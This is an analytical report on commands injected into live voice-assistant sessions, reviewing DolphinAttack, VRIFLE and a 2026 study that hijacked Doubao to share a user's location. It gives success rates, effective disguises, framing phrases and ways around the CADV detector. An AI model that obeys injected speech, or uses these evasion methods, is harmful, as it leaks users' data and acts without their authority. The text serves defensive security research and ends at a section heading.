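# Commands injected into an active voice assistant session: how they escape the user's notice and how they can be detected

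## How a voice session works and what its user can notice

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests. The best known are Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google's Gemini, which people use on phones, watches and smart speakers and in cars. For years they mostly set timers and played music. Their makers have since rebuilt them around language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The newer versions send messages, edit calendars, delete mail and buy things. A voice agent is a voice assistant that runs on a language model and acts through other software.

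A device that accepts voice commands can carry out commands from the wrong person. This is fairly easy to notice when a stranger or a television wakes an idle speaker, because the owner sees it light up and answer a question nobody in the room asked. It is harder to notice when the owner is already talking to the assistant and somebody else slips in a command, which the assistant carries out as though the owner had asked. Because the owner started the conversation, nothing seems odd about the device being lit up and talking. This can happen at any point during a session, which runs from activation until the assistant stops listening.

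### From activation to action

A voice session starts with a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", or with the press of a button. Until then, a small detector on the device checks incoming sound for the wake word and ignores the rest. Once the session starts, the microphone is open and the device passes on whatever the user says next for processing. A light, a tone or an animation usually shows that the microphone is open.

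What happens to the sound next depends on the design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs that the company has used in ChatGPT. In the first, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a response to the transcript, and a third model read the response aloud. Information could get lost between models. The voice itself was lost, for example, since a plain transcript looks the same whether one person spoke the words or two. The second design used a single audio-language model that took in sound directly but still worked in turns. It relied on silence to detect the end of a turn, and a short pause or some background noise could trigger it too early. The current design is "full-duplex", meaning that the model takes in sound and speaks at the same time. Many times a second, it chooses whether to talk, wait, interrupt or use a tool. Because there is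 no longer a point at which the user's turn ends and the input is complete, a stray voice can reach the model at any moment, including while it is speaking.

If the request needs an action, the model issues a tool call, a structured request that makes other software do something. Here the tool call gives a messaging app a recipient and the text to send. The app sends the message, and the assistant says aloud that the message was sent.

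A tool call of this kind works without any record of whose voice asked for it. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in voice agents, treats checking this as a separate stage between sensing and acting. Picking up an instruction does not establish its provenance (who or what it came from), whether the speaker meant it for the device, or whether the speaker had the authority to give it. Most attacks on open sessions work because the assistant picks up the instruction accurately but does not check these three things.

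### Follow-up listening

Early assistants needed the wake word before every request. This was tedious, but it was also a largely accidental safeguard, because each command needed its own activation, and each activation triggered a visible or audible signal from the device.

Amazon loosened the wake-word rule in 2018 with Follow-Up Mode, which kept an Alexa speaker's microphone open and its blue ring lit for five seconds after a reply (MacRumors, 2018). With Alexa+, the current version, Amazon tells customers to say "Alexa" once and keep talking while the blue light bar is visible. The mode is optional, according to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*, and when it is off, every follow-up needs the wake word. On some Echo Show devices, which have a screen and a camera, a user who faces the screen can also interrupt without the wake word, so these devices, at least, use more than sound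 to judge whether a person is addressing them.

Google brought the equivalent feature, Continued Conversation, to its Gemini for Home speakers in April 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google finally fixes one of the biggest reasons to resist upgrading* (2026). The speaker listens for about ten seconds after a reply, and Google lists smart-home control, media, alarms, calendar events and reminders among the uses for follow-ups. The older Google Assistant version worked only for household members who had enrolled their voices and switched it on for themselves. The new one works for everyone in the house once an administrator turns it on, and Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation* specifically mentions guests. Personal results such as Gmail still need an enrolled voice. In the same announcement, Google promises better "side-talk" detection, which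 separates commands from household chatter. This should reduce accidental responses, but it probably would not stop an injected command, because an injected command is not chatter.

Google's speakers also offer Gemini Live, a looser mode that keeps the microphone open for up to 15 seconds after each reply but cannot carry out actions. A user who wants the lights off has to say "Hey Google" again, which ends the chat. Google may have done this for security or may simply not have built the feature yet, but it is the safest of these arrangements because nothing said into the open microphone can trigger an action without a new activation. Gemini Live works differently on phones. Phonandroid's *Cette mise à jour transforme le mode vocal de Gemini en assistant*, from August 2026, reports that it can archive or delete mail on a spoken command and, for paying subscribers outside Europe, start tasks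 that continue for days with the app closed.

Siri already took follow-up questions without the wake word in early 2026, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Update Will Let Users Make Multiple Requests at Once* (2026). In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version that can hold a back-and-forth conversation, access the user's messages and mail, and act across apps. Apple still labels it a beta in December. The sample requests in MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* give an idea of what an injected command could do, such as send all of today's photos to a contact or find the door code that a friend texted. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for the previous system, iOS 26, describes an option that makes people say "Siri" before they can interrupt it. Apple suggests it for users of VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, whose synthetic speech might otherwise cut Siri off. By offering this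 option, Apple acknowledges that a voice other than the user's can get into the conversation.

ChatGPT has the longest sessions. A voice conversation lasts until the user ends it, force-closes the app or hits a usage or length limit, and it can continue in the background while the phone is locked, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*. Subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan get three hours in any 24. Since September 2026 the voice mode has been able to reach connected services. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Voice can now check your email, manage your calendar, search Slack* gives examples such as sending emails and checking financial accounts for duplicate charges. When an action needs approval, OpenAI requires the user to give it on the screen, and a spoken "yes" does not count. This protects only the actions that trigger an approval request. OpenAI also says that the mode suits one-on-one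 conversation and warns that it may respond when people nearby are talking to each other.

So an outsider can have anywhere from a few seconds after a reply to a good part of an afternoon to inject a command. What they could do with that command varies just as much, and is not consistently related to how long they have.

### Prompt injection through a microphone

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model processes, so that the model follows them instead of its user. In a typical text example, somebody hides an instruction in a web page, and an assistant asked to summarise the page follows it. The instruction need not look harmful. A home assistant is supposed to obey "Unlock the front door" when its user says it, so training the model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop someone else from giving the same command.

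Sound makes this worse because a command can reach the model without any mistake by the user. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Piggybacking on Perception*, a study of spoken injections against voice agents, that text and images usually reach a model because the user did something, such as opening a page. A microphone, however, picks up its surroundings all the time and from every direction.

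Text also arrives in pieces. The software around a language model knows which words the user typed and which came from a web page, even if the model then muddles them. A microphone delivers one waveform. If the user's speech is x_b(t) and the attacker's sound is x_adv(t), the device records

y(t) = x_b(t) + x_adv(t)

and has only y(t) to work with. Infinitely many pairs of signals add up to the same recording, so software that wants to pull the two apart has to assume something more, for instance that two voices differ in some measurable way. In concurrent injection, where the attacker plays the command while the user is speaking, the two signals overlap in exactly this manner. But the labelling problem remains even when nobody overlaps. Two people who speak one after the other still share a channel, and the second sentence comes with no mark to show that a different person said it.

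Human and machine hearing also differ. Liu and colleagues describe attacks in which people in the room take the mixed sound for harmless noise, but the model can still recover an instruction from it. A user may therefore be unable to report that somebody else spoke, which is the one fact that would settle the matter.

### What the user can notice

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and other operators of complex systems, gave the standard account of this sort of noticing in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She divided situation awareness into three levels, each of which depends on the one before it. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, Level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. Endsley distinguished awareness from decision and action, since a person can understand a situation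 completely and still respond badly or too late.

For a voice assistant user, Level 1 is hearing the injected command, or seeing or hearing some sign that the device has reacted to it. Level 2 is understanding that the assistant has taken an instruction from somebody else. A user can reach Level 1 without reaching Level 2, by hearing a burst of noise and assuming it came from the street, or by hearing an odd reply and assuming that the assistant misheard. Level 3 is foreseeing the consequence, such as that a message is about to go out, or that the microphone will stay open for another ten seconds and the next voice in the room will count as a command. Endsley's last distinction also matters, because a user who understands everything only when the assistant says "sent" has full awareness but can no longer stop the message.

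The signs themselves are few, and most of them lose their value once a session is open.

| Cue | Somebody else wakes an idle assistant | Somebody else adds a command to an open session |
|---|---|---|
| Activation tone | Sounds when the user has asked for nothing | The user's own activation already explains it |
| Light | Comes on unexpectedly | Is already on, and the user expects it |
| Spoken reply | Comes out of nowhere | Comes when the user is waiting for a reply; only its content can give the attack away |
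| Screen | Wakes, or shows something unfamiliar | Is already active, or is locked in a pocket; the user has to look and read |
| Requested task | There was none, so any action is suspicious | If the assistant also does the user's task, nothing seems to be missing |

The tone and the light don't help a user notice a command injected into an open session. They show that the device is listening, and the blue bar on an Echo looks the same whoever is speaking. Some users never had the tone, because on Google's speakers it is a setting they have to turn on. These signals are useful when an attacker targets an idle device, because the user doesn't expect it to be listening. In an open session the user already expects the device to be listening, and no light on any of these products shows that someone else is giving the command.

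The spoken reply is probably the best remaining cue if it names what the assistant did. "I've messaged Anna and unlocked the door" would alert most people who listened to the end, whereas "Done" could refer to any action. How Siri replies depends on how the user activated it. According to Apple, Siri responds without sound after a button press if the phone is in Silent mode, which leaves only the screen as a cue.

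Screens show more detail, but people who chose to speak instead of type may be too busy to watch one, for example because they are driving or washing dishes. ChatGPT shows its replies as text while it speaks them, which helps a user who is watching. The full transcript appears only afterwards, and OpenAI cautions that it may not match what people said, especially where speech overlapped. It is therefore least reliable where a user would look for an injected command.

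Users can catch a clumsy attack, in which the assistant drops their request and does the attacker's, by checking whether the task they requested got done. This check fails when the assistant does both, or when the attack takes effect later. Alexa+ can hold an instruction to buy a product until the price drops, and in Amazon's own example it completes the purchase at 3 a.m. while the customer sleeps. Wang and colleagues raise a related worry that, in assistants with memory, planted information can sit unused and then shape a later conversation. By then the user has little reason to connect the result with a noise heard weeks earlier.

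Ordinary faults make all of this easy to explain away. Voice assistants mishear, interrupt and answer people who were not talking to them. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google was still fixing bugs in Gemini for Home's follow-up commands in late November 2026. Someone who has lived with such a device for a year has learned to dismiss strange behaviour as a fault, and is usually right. This affects Endsley's second level, comprehension, the most, because the user notices the sign but attributes it to the wrong cause.

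### The attacker

The standard attacker is a third party who controls neither the device nor the user's speech. Liu and colleagues assume that this attacker cannot see the model's internals, its standing instructions or the logic by which it calls tools, and can only make sound near the microphone, with imperfect timing and from an awkward distance. They treat the user's voice as the only thing in the room the assistant should trust. The attacker succeeds by getting the assistant to do something the user did not authorise, such as moving money or giving away private data, without making the user suspicious. An attack that works but that the user notices at once is a partial failure, because the user may still be able to cancel the payment or change the lock code.

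In some known attacks, the attacker is in a different position from the standard attacker. In one attack against Gemini on phones, the attacker silently sends text that arrives as a notification, and the user says the "yes". Attacks that hide instructions inside a recording can require the attacker to work with the model's internals beforehand, which the standard attacker cannot do. Impostor skills are add-ons for Alexa or Google Assistant that pass themselves off as something else, so the attacker's own software runs part of the session.

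## Commands played while the user is speaking: the Doubao phone study

An attacker who wants to use somebody else's open session has to get a command through while the user, who is usually closer to the microphone, is talking. In July 2026 Liu and colleagues set out to show that this is possible. They tested eleven audio-language models with simulated tools, and then a phone on which Doubao, an assistant made by the Chinese company ByteDance, can operate other apps. In the case they describe in most detail, a user asked about the weather and a travel route, and the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker.

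### Earlier inaudible attacks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had already demonstrated silent commands in *DolphinAttack*. They shifted spoken commands to frequencies above human hearing and played them at phones and speakers. A microphone's circuits distort the ultrasound slightly, which recreates the original speech at ordinary frequencies before the device can filter the ultrasound out, so the speech recogniser receives a normal command while the owner hears nothing. In tests across 16 device models, the researchers got an iPhone to start a video call, put another phone into airplane mode and interfered with the navigation system of an Audi, among other things.

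They assumed that the device might be near its owner but not in use, for instance in a pocket or on the far side of a desk, so they had to wake it first. They also saw that the screen or the spoken reply might expose the attack, and proposed that an attacker dim the screen and turn down the volume.

In the attack described in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023), the attacker does not need to be nearby, because the victim's own loudspeaker plays commands hidden in an app, a web page or a video. The paper also sets a stricter standard of stealth, requiring that the user hear neither the command nor the assistant's reply, since a reply such as "your door is open" would reveal the attack. When one device both played and received the command, the attack could silence the reply only on Siri, because the other assistants used a single volume setting for replies and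 media. The paper assumes that nobody is using the attacked device at the time, for example because the owner is asleep.

Xia and colleagues also observed that assistants compared the speaker's voice with the owner's when detecting the wake word, but the researchers knew of none that did so for the command that followed. Somebody who injects a command into an open session therefore avoids the voice check, because the user has already passed it.

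*Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these studies to deal with a user who is present and talking. Li and colleagues chose this setting because a session in progress helps hide an attack. When they used the older method of playing plain ultrasonic commands over ordinary speech, the recogniser produced the attacker's text in 0 of 120 trials. Their own attack, VRIFLE, succeeded in all 120. Instead of a command, it plays an inaudible sound, computed in advance, that pushes the recogniser from whatever the user is saying towards the attacker's sentence and suppresses the rest.

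The attacker must know the internals of the recogniser to compute that sound. AudioHijack, the attack described in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), has the same requirement. Liu and colleagues, who do not discuss VRIFLE, did not give their attacker this knowledge.

### Being heard and being obeyed

A command that arrives while the user is speaking faces two problems. The first is acoustic, because the user's voice is the loudest sound in the recording and covers quieter ones. Liu and colleagues therefore strengthen the injected speech, even out its volume, and fit it into the time the user is talking. They reason that the harder a sound is to understand, the louder it can be before anyone becomes suspicious.

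The other problem is that even a model that recovers both sentences perfectly has to choose between them, and one is a coherent request from the person who opened the session. Liu and colleagues therefore begin the injected command with a short phrase that makes it look like a system notice or the next step in the conversation. Of the six phrases they compared, the most effective presents the user's request as already finished and had an attack success rate of 60.79%. The least effective imitates a model's private reasoning and had a rate of 19.72%. They compared the phrases only with one another, so it is unclear how much any of them adds to a bare command. But the spread suggests that when these models choose an instruction, they rely heavily on how the conversation seems to be going, which a stranger can imitate much more easily than the user's voice.

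Liu and colleagues tested ten ways of disguising the injected speech, which they sort into three families:

- **Inaudible commands** use DolphinAttack or a related high-frequency method. They suit an office or a library, where any strange noise would stand out.
- **Commands that are hard to understand** make a sound, but one that resembles pulses, rustling or distorted background noise. A very quiet whisper also belongs here. The intended settings are streets and cars.
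- **Commands that the listener misunderstands** are plain speech, but speeded up, in a dialect or in a foreign language. In a café full of conversations, another voice attracts little attention, and the model may know more languages than the person holding the phone.

In Endsley's terms, the user does not perceive an inaudible command at all. In the other two families, the user can perceive something, but the attacker relies on them not comprehending it. None of the three families hides what the assistant does next.

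### Results on eleven models

For the benchmark, Liu and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of instructions covering eight kinds of situation, such as smart homes, finance and navigation. Each pair has a harmless request from the user and a harmful one from the attacker. The researchers used synthetic voices to turn the pairs into 2,160 attack recordings, mixing the attacker's speech into the user's. The models could call more than 50 simulated tools, and the software recorded every call. Another language model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, helped judge whose instruction each model had followed. The published rates are consistent with 200 trials for each combination of model and method, or 22,000 trials in all.

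On average, the eleven models followed the injected command in 49.37% of trials. The table shows this rate for six of them, along with how often they completed the user's own request.

| Model | Own request completed, no attack | Own request completed, under attack | Injected command followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 93.00% | 41.00% | 69.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.00% | 36.80% | 59.70% |
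| GPT-4o-audio preview | 83.00% | 29.30% | 49.60% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.50% | 34.60% | 45.10% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.50% | 16.85% | 32.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.00% | 10.10% | 26.95% |
| Average of all eleven | 75.95% | 25.22% | 49.37% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, has the lowest attack success rate, but that alone is a poor reason to choose it, because it also failed at most of what its users asked when there was no attack. A model that often cannot carry out a clear spoken request will also often fail to carry out one partly masked by other speech. Dividing the last column by the first roughly corrects for this. Flash-Lite is unremarkable on this measure, having followed injected commands about 64% as often as it completed ordinary requests, compared with 74% for Gemini 3 Pro and 60% for GPT-4o-audio.

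Liu and colleagues describe a "capability paradox", in which better perception makes a model more useful but also easier to hijack. Their figures mostly fit this, but Qwen3-Omni-Flash is an exception. It was the best of the eleven models at ordinary requests, by half a point, yet its attack success rate was below average, and the same rough correction gives it 48%, the lowest of all. A model can apparently follow its user's speech well without following other people's speech equally well. It is unclear why this model resisted the attacks better, and finding out would probably help defenders more than another demonstration that Gemini 3 Pro is vulnerable. The test may also be slightly biased against Gemini 3 Pro, because Liu and colleagues used that model to expand their seed instructions into the full set, and it may follow its own phrasing more easily.

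Success depended more on how the command was disguised than on which model was attacked. DolphinAttack succeeded in 81.55% of trials on average, and in 92% against Gemini 3 Pro, while whispering succeeded in 5.77% on average. By family, average success was about 76% for inaudible commands, 57% for those that a listener misunderstands and 34% for those that are hard to understand. The overall rate of 49.37% therefore understates what an attacker who chose a method sensibly could achieve in these conditions.

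That is hard to reconcile with the 0 of 120 that Li and colleagues recorded for plain ultrasonic commands played over speech. Loudness alone cannot explain the difference, because they still found serious transcription errors when the ultrasonic command was far louder than the user. Scoring may explain part of it, since the older test required the recogniser to output the attacker's sentence, whereas a language model can act on the gist of a badly garbled one. The framing phrases may help too. The benchmark is also a digital simulation, and DolphinAttack depends on a physical flaw in microphones, so the result is only as good as the simulation of that flaw. The later tests on a real phone, in which inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, are more informative.

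The simulated tools limit what the benchmark can show about harm. One of them corrupts all of a user's media files on request, a function no reasonable developer would give an assistant. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as proof that a deployed product would carry out the same actions. The rates measure how often a model requests the attacker's action, but a real product may still block the request, lack the tool or ask the user first.

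### Angle, distance and overlap

Sound weakens and bounces off walls in a real room, so Liu and colleagues repeated the attacks over the air. They kept the source half a metre from the device and moved it in steps from directly in front to directly at the side. The average attack success rate fell from 69% to 28%, though some combinations of model and method still worked about half the time from the side. Direction therefore matters a good deal, but it isn't enough to make a phone safe.

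Distance weakened the inaudible commands more than the spoken ones. In a small additional test, the researchers played a foreign-language command to three further models from two, three, four and five metres, and it worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance. On one model, the command failed at three metres but worked at four and five, which suggests that chance played a large part. Still, an attacker five metres away would be across a fairly big room and would not look like somebody interfering with a phone.

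Liu and colleagues found that the attack success rate held steady or rose as the injected command covered a larger share of the user's speech. This is surprising, because a command played during a pause doesn't have to compete with the user's voice. An attacker therefore doesn't need to wait for a pause, so talking continuously doesn't protect the user.

When the injected command covered more than three quarters of the user's speech, however, models often completed the user's own request less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues sorted existing recordings by overlap, so other differences between the recordings, such as the length of the two sentences, may explain some of the effect. Still, the result suggests that playing a command over the user's speech, which helps to hide its sound, also makes it more likely that the user's request fails and the user wonders why.

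### The phone

The phone in the study was almost certainly the nubia M153, which the Chinese manufacturer ZTE sold in a small batch from December 2025 with a preview version of Doubao's phone assistant. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *豆包手机将批量上市 样机曾引发巨大争议* that the batch sold out within a day. The assistant reads the screen and operates apps much as a person would. When critics worried about an AI having free access to the whole phone, Doubao replied that the user had to authorise the assistant and that it would not grant sensitive permissions on the user's behalf.

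In the demonstration, the user asked Doubao to check the city's weather and plan a route. While the user was speaking, the attacker played a command to share the phone's live location through a map app and text the link to the attacker's number. The assistant opened the app, turned on location sharing and sent the message.

The choice of request probably helped the attack go unnoticed. Someone who has just asked for a route expects a map to open and may well expect the phone to use their location, whereas someone who had asked for a kitchen timer would have had more reason to be suspicious. The assistant had better evidence of an attack than the user did, because checking the weather or finding a route doesn't require texting a third person. It could have compared the voices or asked whether the user wanted to share their location with that number. Liu and colleagues built a detector called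 CADV to compare voices, and they suggest a spoken question as a fallback.

Liu and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made, so the case shows that the attack can work on a real product but not how often. The text places the user in a noisy office, but the accompanying figure places the user in a quiet one. This matters because office noise could hide a faint sound from the user but would also interfere with the command. The account ends when the message is sent and leaves out what the assistant told the user at that point, which is the most important missing detail.

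### Testing the claim about awareness

According to Liu and colleagues, the attack on the phone "reduces the user's situational awareness" by exploiting a session that the user trusts. This is plausible, but their experiment tests only part of this claim.

The researchers recruited 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40, all with normal hearing. Each volunteer asked the Doubao phone for the weather and a route while the researchers injected commands, ten times for each of the three families, giving 600 judgements. Sessions took place both indoors and outdoors. The volunteers did not know when or in what form the injections would come. The researchers recorded how often volunteers noticed an odd sound (awareness) and how often they understood what it meant (comprehension).

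Both were low for inaudible commands. Volunteers often noticed the pulses and other noises in the hard-to-understand family, so Liu and colleagues consider these commands suitable only for noisy places. With dialects and foreign languages, volunteers might notice a voice without understanding the command. This is decent evidence that listeners can miss the sound of an attack. The study may even understate how often they do, because the volunteers worked in the laboratory, so they presumably knew something about the experiment and listened harder than strangers would.

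Situational awareness also includes noticing that the phone has done something the user did not ask for, which the two measures do not capture. A person who does not hear the injected command can still see a text message being sent or hear the assistant announce it. The researchers also say they limited the volunteers' interactions to harmless commands, so even a volunteer watching the screen may have had nothing alarming to see.

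An earlier study has the same gap. To test *PhantomSound* (2023), an attack that uses short bursts of noise, the researchers had 20 volunteers pretend to talk to a voice assistant while the attack sounds played. They then asked whether the sounds seemed like normal noise, seemed abnormal or carried a recognisable meaning. Fewer than half of the volunteers found the sounds abnormal, even close by. The questions were again about the noise, and there was no real assistant whose behaviour the volunteers could have noticed.

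Liu and colleagues' results include two signs of an attack that a user might notice without hearing it. One is that the user's request often goes undone. Across the eleven models, completion of the user's task fell from 75.95% without an attack to 25.22% with one, so the task failed about three times as often.

A failed request is a better warning of an attack when the user's requests rarely fail. The average model in the benchmark failed at one request in four without any attack, so a failure is weak evidence of one. Gemini 3 Pro failed at only 7% of ordinary requests and 59% under attack, so its failures are stronger evidence. But better models are also more capable of carrying out both the user's request and the injected command. For Gemini 3 Pro, the shares of completed requests and successful injections add up to 110%, so both must have succeeded in at least 10% of trials. With the high-frequency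 method, the shares add up to 137.5%, so both must have succeeded in at least 37.5%.

The second cue is the assistant's reply. Liu and colleagues give eight examples, one for each kind of situation. In one, the user asks the assistant to turn up the living-room air conditioning while the injected command concerns the burglar alarm, and the assistant replies that the anti-theft alarm system has been turned off. In all eight, the assistant names the injected action and doesn't mention the user's request. Liu and colleagues describe these attacks as imperceptible to the user, which may be true of the injected sound but can't be true of the reply if the assistant reads it aloud to somebody who is paying attention.

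The assistant's reply has limits as a warning. These replies come from a test environment, and a product might say only "done". The reply also comes after the action. The homeowner can switch the alarm back on, but the phone user can only stop sharing a location that the attacker has already seen. An attacker can also interfere with the reply. One of the target commands that Li and colleagues tried with VRIFLE turns the volume down and disconnects the device, and it succeeded in about 93% of tests.

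The researchers also came closer than any others in this report to asking how users interpret an assistant's misbehavior. In one version of VRIFLE, the attacker records the user's request and replays it after the injected command, so the user's task is done slightly late. The researchers played clips with delays of one to five seconds to 140 students and asked those who found a delay uncomfortable what they thought had caused it. Only 11 of the 140 suspected an attack, and nearly all the others blamed the network or the device. This shows that people readily assume an innocent cause when one is available. It doesn't show that they would ignore a strange reply, such as an announcement about a burglar alarm, which is a much stronger hint than a delay.

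A better test would be simple. Volunteers would use the phone for an ordinary task while the researchers injected a command that triggered a harmless but visible action. Afterwards, the researchers would ask whether the phone had done anything unexpected. They could also record whether anyone tried to cancel the action. Without such a test, the evidence suggests that users may not hear the attack, but it doesn't show how many would notice its effects.

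### After the study

The models in the benchmark now have successors, but there appears to be no published test of the same attack on the current generation. The old figures are a poor guide to how the newer models would perform. If the capability paradox holds, they should be easier to hijack because they understand speech better, but Qwen3-Omni-Flash suggests that it does not always hold. The benchmark also used finished recordings, so it did not test whether an attacker could insert a command while a full-duplex model is talking.

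Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen before publication, but do not say that either team confirmed or fixed the problem. Neither team seems to have replied in public. The closest to a public reply is a statement Doubao made in February 2026 about a different weakness, in which malicious emails and text messages could steer the phone assistant. The Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通 reports in *【ＡＩ】網傳豆包手機助手涉安全漏洞，豆包：惡意傳播並誇大風險* that Doubao accused its critics of exaggerating, but also said it had strengthened its protections. Doubao's main defence was that the assistant does not carry out high-risk operations without an instruction from the user. Concurrent injection gets around this rule because the assistant mistakes the attacker's instruction for the user's.

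ByteDance released the consumer version of the assistant in September 2026 on a new phone, the nubia NaviX Ultra, and offered it to M153 owners as an update. 智东西's *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the launch, describes a button that checks the user's fingerprint when they press it to call the assistant. This is a strong check on who opens the session, but it doesn't check who speaks afterwards. ByteDance also improved wake-word detection at a distance and in noise, so that people can call the assistant while cooking. If recognition of the commands themselves improves in similar ways, that could also help an attacker across the room.

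Two other features in the same release might help a defender, although ByteDance did not present them that way. The assistant can tell speakers apart in a recording, which ByteDance offers for transcribing and summarising meetings. Applied to live commands, this would at least reveal that more than one person had spoken, but it would have to work on overlapping and disguised speech, which is much harder than a meeting where people mostly take turns. The phone also shows the assistant's task queue on the lock screen, where someone might notice a task the user never requested if it takes long enough.

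The clearest change limits what the assistant can do, whoever is speaking. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reports that app makers can now declare that they do not want the assistant to operate their apps, and that Doubao has promised to respect this. In October, Doubao also restricted the assistant's use of banking, payment and credit apps on its own initiative. By then its list of apps that the assistant will not operate had grown to 166 and covered both phones, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力*. Industry insiders quoted there mention mistaken transfers and unsettled liability rather than injected speech, but the restriction also prevents an attacker from opening a banking app on the list, even if the assistant receives the injected command perfectly. Text messages and location sharing are not financial functions,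 however, so the October restriction alone would not have stopped the command in the phone case.

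## Separating the voices: the CADV detector

Liu and colleagues built CADV (Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification) to detect concurrent injection. It checks a recording before the assistant's model receives it, and blocks the request if the recording contains a second voice saying something intelligible. On their benchmark, CADV cut the average attack success rate from 49.37% to about 13.9%. But it flagged 35% of harmless requests when the researchers added meeting noise, so it would be very annoying to use in an office.

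### How CADV works

CADV uses MossFormer2, a neural network for overlapping speech, to separate the user's voice from any other sound in the recording. The network produces a main track, which CADV treats as the user's voice, and a secondary track, which may contain an injected command, harmless noise or almost nothing. CADV then runs three tests.

The energy test compares how strong the two tracks are:

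r = RMS(secondary track) / RMS(main track)

RMS, or root mean square, is a standard measure of a signal's average strength. If r is below a fixed threshold δ, CADV treats the secondary track as silence and lets the request through.

The voice test asks whether both tracks come from the same person. A second network, CAM++, turns each track into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. CADV compares the two lists by their cosine similarity:

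S = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

S is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. If S falls below a threshold τ(r), CADV classifies the voices as belonging to different people. The threshold depends on r because embeddings of faint tracks are unreliable, and Liu and colleagues found that a fixed threshold tended to cause false alarms. They do not publish the function, but presumably the threshold is lower when the secondary track is quiet, so that a bigger difference between the voices is required.

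For the transcript test, a speech recogniser writes down the words in the secondary track. The test is met if the transcript W is longer than a minimum length and isn't just laughter, interjections or similar sounds. The complete rule is:

Block if r > δ and S < τ(r) and W is meaningful speech

Suppose a user in a kitchen asks for tomorrow's weather while somebody outside the open window plays a command to unlock the front door. All the numbers here are invented. The main track has a strength of 0.20 and the secondary track 0.05, so r is 0.25, well above a δ of 0.05. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three, with (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the user and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for the stranger. Both vectors have length 1, so S = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If τ(0.25) is 0.45, S is below the threshold and the voices count as different. The transcript has five words and the minimum is three,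 so CADV blocks the request.

If the second sound had been a child laughing, the transcript test would have correctly let the request through. If the attacker had played a recording of the user's own voice, S might have been 0.9 and CADV would have let the command through. If a dinner guest had been telling another guest about a film, CADV would have blocked a harmless request about the weather, because the audio would have met all three tests.

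Liu and colleagues meant the transcript test to detect valid commands in the secondary track, but it only checks for speech of a certain length. Most conversation qualifies, which is why the dinner guest causes a false alarm. The detector raises an alarm only when all three tests are positive, which reduces false alarms but lets an attacker avoid detection by evading any one test. For example, a command that the assistant's model can interpret but the speech recogniser cannot transcribe would go undetected, however different the voices were.

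### Results against the ten attacks

Liu and colleagues report the attack success rate with and without CADV for each way of disguising the command. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of successful attacks that CADV prevented.

| Disguise | Success without CADV | Success with CADV | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic (DolphinAttack) | 81.55% | 33.95% | 58% |
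| Pulses | 75.50% | 25.09% | 67% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% | 60% |
| Other high-frequency method | 70.55% | 2.32% | 97% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% | 66% |
| Noise texture | 48.95% | 6.18% | 87% |
| Speeded-up speech | 42.32% | 20.36% | 52% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 32.95% | 2.32% | 93% |
| Inverted spectrum | 7.59% | 0.68% | 91% |
| Whisper | 5.77% | 0.55% | 90% |
| Average | 49.37% | 13.93% | 72% |

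This is a large improvement, and CADV nearly eliminates several of the attacks. But the average again overstates how well the defence works, because an attacker can choose the method. Someone who knew that an assistant used CADV would pick ultrasound, a foreign language or pulses, and would still succeed in a quarter to a third of attempts.

The ultrasonic result is also hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' account of detection. They report detection rates above 80% for several attacks and say CADV does especially well against DolphinAttack and the other high-frequency method. But 33.95% of ultrasonic attacks still succeeded, so if CADV blocks every attack it detects, it can have detected at most about 66% of them. That is too low to fit their description of DolphinAttack, although the results for the other high-frequency method do fit. The researchers may have measured detection on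 different recordings, or counted an attack as detected before applying the transcript test. They don't explain the difference, and the success rate is the safer figure because it measures what the assistant went on to do.

A device maker could cover this gap with other detectors. Wang and colleagues describe several that look for physical traces of ultrasound instead of a second voice. EarArray compares how much the sound weakens from one microphone to the next, and MicGuard looks for leftovers of the high-frequency signal that carried the command. These detectors depend on the device's microphones and on the type of attack, and they would not detect a command in a foreign language, which is ordinary sound.

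Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that the defence also held up in experiments on the Doubao phone, but they report figures for CADV only on the benchmark. They also don't report how often the assistant completes the user's own request when CADV is running. If CADV discards the whole recording, the user is safe but has to ask again.

### Warnings in the prompt

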